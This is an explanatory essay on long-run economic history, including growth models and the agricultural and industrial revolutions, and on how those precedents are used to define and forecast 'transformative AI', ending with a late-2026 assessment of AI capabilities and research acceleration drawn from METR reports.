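Karnofsky guessed that life nevertheless got worse for the average person. He thinks most people before farming lived in nomadic groups with little formal hierarchy. Settled societies had rulers and often slaves, and perhaps twice the rate of violent death, and he found no clear benefit to make up for this. Infant and child mortality stayed about the same. In the data he collected, men before farming were between 5'3" and 5'6" tall, much like later Europeans, so the data do not show the six-inch fall that De Long described.

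He stressed that he could easily change his mind. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy at only about 20 years, and if they are right, health may have improved slowly throughout history. The agricultural revolution seriously rivals the Industrial Revolution in its effect on how many people could live, but it probably made their lives worse, though nobody knows by how much.

### One break or a long acceleration

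Economists disagree about whether the growth rate of world output jumped a few times or sped up continuously. Robin Hanson took the first view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He described the history of total world output as three "modes", each with its own steady growth rate.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
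| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To join an old mode x to a new one y, Hanson used the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The switch is sudden when a is high and very gradual when a is near zero. The best fit was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry, so the industrial transition is slow even in a model made of separate modes. Hanson's explanation was that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming. World output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote, because in his model the transition was still under way.

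Roodman modelled a continuous acceleration instead. At its core is one equation:

growth rate = s·yᴮ

Here y is total world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, for example because more people produce ideas that everyone can use. Roodman added random shocks and a term for depreciation, fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, and got a B of about 0.55. In the simple equation, that means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Taken literally, the model predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047, so it must stop being accurate at some point.

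In this model the Industrial Revolution is mostly one more stretch of a curve that was already getting steeper. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts, and output since 1960 has been lower. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, the probability of output as high as that of 1820 was about 0.1, which is low but not low enough to reject the model. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a similar result from what the research group called a very crude analysis. When the group plotted the economy's doubling time against its size, the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the trend.

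Both models describe total output, whereas Muehlhauser charted income per person. Roodman's model fits income per person much worse, and he wrote that this was presumably because it accelerated so suddenly. Total output may therefore have accelerated fairly smoothly for thousands of years, while the average person's income stayed almost flat until output began to grow faster than population, and then rose sharply.

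The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that anyone can tell how sudden the change was. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. He found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth did speed up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a long-standing trend did.

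Garfinkel tested a stricter claim than Roodman's, since Kremer's version requires B to equal 1. But his complaint about the data applies to both, because Roodman took his ancient population figures from the same atlas as Kremer. Roodman checked what happens if all the old output figures are too high or too low, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. That check covers errors that all run in the same direction, but it cannot make up for guessed figures.

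The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the bad data removes evidence both for and against a long acceleration. He also said that models with separate growth modes need more parameters and still poorly fit the better data since 1500. The shape of growth before 1500 therefore remains largely unknown. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable "though ambiguous" fit with acceleration, which seems about right.

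### When it began and what caused it

The English records are much better, and they show growth well before the factories. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for plagues, which raised wages by killing workers. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 2 percent per decade from 1600 adds up to about 37 percent by 1760, when Muehlhauser's pre-industrial era ends. They attributed much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important in production, rather than to faster productivity growth.

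Workers waited longer for the benefits. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, combined income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into one measure of welfare for England. Between 1760 and 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, but real wages fell, inequality grew and people worked longer, so welfare shrank by about 0.3 percentage points a year. From 1800 to 1850 it grew by about 0.7 points a year because wages rose, although health stagnated. Gallardo Albarrán thought that workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850. In the first country to industrialise, then, health and wages improved at different times, and Muehlhauser's picture of measures all rising together holds only over a longer period.

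These dates make it hard to name a single cause. Steam engines and mechanical spinning cannot explain productivity growth that began in 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues pointed out that this growth also began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose political reforms some people credit with starting it. Others argue that the Black Death changed European society in ways that led to the Renaissance, then the Scientific Revolution and finally industry. Muehlhauser thought this possible but called it "a very long chain of speculation".

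He was hardly more certain of his working assumption that the Industrial Revolution caused the gains. In a footnote, he said it was plausible that the Revolution was the main cause of most or all of the bends in his chart, but he was not sure he should call it probable. He also asked in passing which events the term refers to. He noted that knowing the causes would help predict which future events could produce another change as large.

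## How the chart serves as a yardstick for transformative AI

Before Muehlhauser drew the chart, his employer, Open Philanthropy, already thought advanced AI might bring the next change of this size. In May 2016 it was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. As background to that plan, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's report followed in 2017, and in 2019 he used its chart in a short note for Open Philanthropy's website.

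Muehlhauser (2019) wrote *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* to correct what he saw as a common misunderstanding of the definition. He did not blame people for it, since talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was everywhere and usually meant something much smaller. People who use that phrase count electricity and the internal combustion engine as part of a second industrial revolution and computers as part of a third. Muehlhauser argued from the chart that the change following the first industrial revolution was much larger than either of these, and larger than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. The chart illustrates an existing definition and is not evidence that AI will have such an effect. Muehlhauser called the view that it will "very contentious" and did not defend it in the note.

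His comparison with the later industrial revolutions is also weaker than the rest. By De Long's figures, about nine-tenths of the dollar rise in income per person between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900, with or without the adjustment for new goods, and most of the rise came after 1900 on a logarithmic scale too. The chart shows one long transition that includes electricity and computers, so it cannot separate their effects from those of the first factories.

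### Two definitions and a forecast

Karnofsky thought that his definition by historical effect left too much room for judgement, so he added a second one based mostly on what AI systems can do. AI counts as transformative under this capability definition if it meets at least one of three criteria:

- AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
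- AI systems can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the capability definition would quite likely meet the historical one. He also wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. An AI system that was very good at a few kinds of science and poor at everything else could still be transformative.

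Karnofsky used the capability definition for his forecast, which gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. Surveys of AI researchers gave his forecast some support, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with a few technical advisers, among them Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He acknowledged that these advisers were friends and not a representative sample.

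The 2019 note repeated the forecast next to a chart of historical effects. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he meant only that developments in the next few decades might more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He did not mean that the chart's lines would bend again by 2036, though the placement could easily imply it. He suggested that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed, although most of it had not yet happened.

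This makes the forecast more plausible but much harder to check. Income per person in 1810 was hardly above its level in 1800, and life expectancy had barely moved, so nobody could have seen from such a chart that anything was locked in. Even with hindsight, Muehlhauser wrote only that the change "may have been" locked in. If AI follows the same pattern, the change will show up on the chart decades after the chance to influence it has passed.

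### What the yardstick does for a funder

For a grantmaker, the chart's main use is to distinguish between benefits of very different sizes that might all be called "huge". Muehlhauser's example was a universal cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less on average elsewhere. World life expectancy rose by about 36 years after industrialisation, nearly 13 times the US gain from a cure. He expected a cure to have a roughly comparable effect on economic well-being, and little or no effect on energy, technology or political freedom.

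Muehlhauser thought it very probable that AI able to automate most human labour and the prevention of a large nuclear war would each matter vastly more than a cure for cancer. He had no precise estimates for either. The comparison covers only importance, and he wrote that a funder must still ask whether a problem is tractable and neglected.

### Which measure, and how fast

Karnofsky's historical definition does not specify a measure for "comparable." On Muehlhauser's chart, three of the six lines have little or no room to repeat their changes after 1800. The share of people in extreme poverty cannot fall below zero, and the share living in democracies cannot rise above 100 percent. World life expectancy was about 66 years in 2000, so another gain of 36 years would take it past 100. Only income, energy capture and war-making capacity could multiply again, and a large rise in war-making capacity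 might be a disaster.

Another difficulty is that Karnofsky's definition also names the agricultural revolution, which probably made the average person's life worse, so it would fail a test based on well-being per person. The chart starts too late to include it, so it shows only the precedent that turned out well for people, even though an equally large transition could leave most people worse off.

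If the term "transformative AI" is to pick out anything unusual, the change it describes has to be faster than the existing trend, not just large. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900. At that rate, income per person would repeat the 34-fold rise on Muehlhauser's chart in about 180 years without transformative AI.

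### Growth rates as a threshold

Researchers who needed a number for their forecasts used economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did so in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she began with an impact as large as that of the industrial or agricultural revolution, then made it measurable as growth ten times faster than today's. According to Davidson, that meant world output growing by 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra put the probability of this at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

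Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, examined whether economics ruled out such numbers. He set his own threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. His main argument was that AI could restart a feedback loop that had sped up growth for most of history. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, until richer families began to have fewer children around 1880. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could speed up again.

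He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. Economists in the survey he cited were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, but the survey had no questions about AI.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a lower bar in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't account for. If it normally grew by 1 percent a year, AI would have to raise that to at least 3 to 5 percent.

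The Industrial Revolution would probably have failed these tests while it was happening. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that English productivity growth became only about two and a half times as fast in the early nineteenth century, and De Long's index of world technology shows nothing close to a tenfold acceleration until after 1870. A tenfold acceleration therefore describes the entire transition fairly well, but someone using it as a test in 1850 would have concluded that nothing transformative was under way.

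Growth thresholds are definite and capture speed, but they ignore health and political freedom, and they may miss part of the economic effect. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. A growth threshold would also miss AI that helped a government suppress dissent permanently, which could meet Karnofsky's surveillance criterion without making anyone richer.

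### Levels of transformation

Another response is to split the term up. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity, for example, would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. They then ask how broad and how extreme the change is.

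| Level | Change that AI could bring | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, but mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, with radical changes in measures of progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

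Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky called transformative AI. They use the plain term for something closer to the fourth industrial revolution that Muehlhauser wanted to exclude, so anyone comparing forecasts needs to check which usage each one follows. Their scheme usefully names large changes that are smaller than the one Muehlhauser's chart shows. They still cite his report for what counts as radical, rather than settling that themselves, and plot two of the series he used, GDP and war-making capacity.

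They also point out that clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society, caused the two great revolutions, and that no single technology clearly caused either. They think AI may be an exception of sorts, because it is a method that produces many technologies.

### Two precedents

Karnofsky argued that because two such events have happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. That is right, but two events are too few to give a useful probability. Two events in 10,000 years would imply a chance of about 0.4 percent in any 20-year period, while one event in 300 years would imply about 7 percent. Karnofsky's 10 percent is higher than both, so most of the support for it has to come from evidence about AI.

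Writers still draw opposite lessons from the precedent. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the world may be about to undergo the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution. They reason that human intelligence currently limits what the economy can do, and that AI could make intelligence abundant. In their volume, the economist Ben Jones warns that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

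*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range AI forecasts, suggests instead that technological growth from AI may soon slow down if the easiest innovations are gone. Productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries for decades, and progress in farming and cancer research has become harder.

Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, objected in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that talking about an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Muehlhauser's chart partly supports this, since energy is only one of its six lines and engines alone do not explain the spread of democracy. The productivity slowdown is a good reason to doubt that growth will speed up by itself, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because people were doing the research during the slowdown.

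### Size and leverage

Even if AI has an impact on this scale, people may not be able to steer it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today. It is hard to think of anything he could have done with a lasting and foreseeable effect. The same is true of people who worked on the early steam engine or the wheel. Garfinkel argued that someone trying to improve the distant future needs leverage, meaning there must be something that could go either way and would then stay that way for a very long time.

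He found few examples in history. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but hardly anyone could have predicted which early choices would turn out to be good. He also doubted that people would make any truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid.

This is a serious problem for a funder who goes straight from the chart to a grant. Muehlhauser's idea of lock-in makes it worse, because if the outcome was settled by 1810, the useful time to act came before anyone could recognise it. But Garfinkel did not conclude that funders should leave AI alone. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, and AI safety and governance at least had plausible ways to achieve it. By his count, probably fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. The argument for funding that work therefore depends on specific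 risks, such as accidents or war, rather than on the size of the Industrial Revolution.

### The definitions applied to late 2026

By December 2026 AI had not met either of Karnofsky's definitions, though it had come much closer to the capability definition. World output was growing far more slowly than 30 percent a year, people still did most of the world's paid work, and AI had not visibly changed the trend in world life expectancy. Under the historical definition, this meant only that the effect had not yet appeared, since the same measures would have looked equally unremarkable in 1810.

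AI has advanced furthest on the criterion about scientists. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics, which is a central part of a mathematician's job. They also became able to complete much longer software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In January, the median forecast of Cotra, by then at METR, was that the best model would complete tasks of about 24 hours half the time by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still rapid and was becoming harder to measure.

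AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

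But Karnofsky's criterion requires *all* the necessary functions of a scientist, including choosing what to work on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

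How much the faster research matters for the chart depends on whether it leads to still faster research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power contradicts the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but Davidson still thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

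It is harder to say how close AI is to meeting the criterion about jobs. Employment figures cannot settle the question, because Karnofsky asked what AI systems could do at a competitive cost, and employers may take years to adopt those systems. METR's tests don't settle it either, because they cover software and research, whereas much of the world's work in 2016 was farming, building, cleaning and caring for people.

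The other two criteria partly depend on hindsight. People must "ultimately" credit a technology developed by AI scientists with a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or surveillance or weapons must drive one. Karnofsky wrote the capability definition partly to help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived, but only the jobs criterion lets them do so before the historical effects appear.
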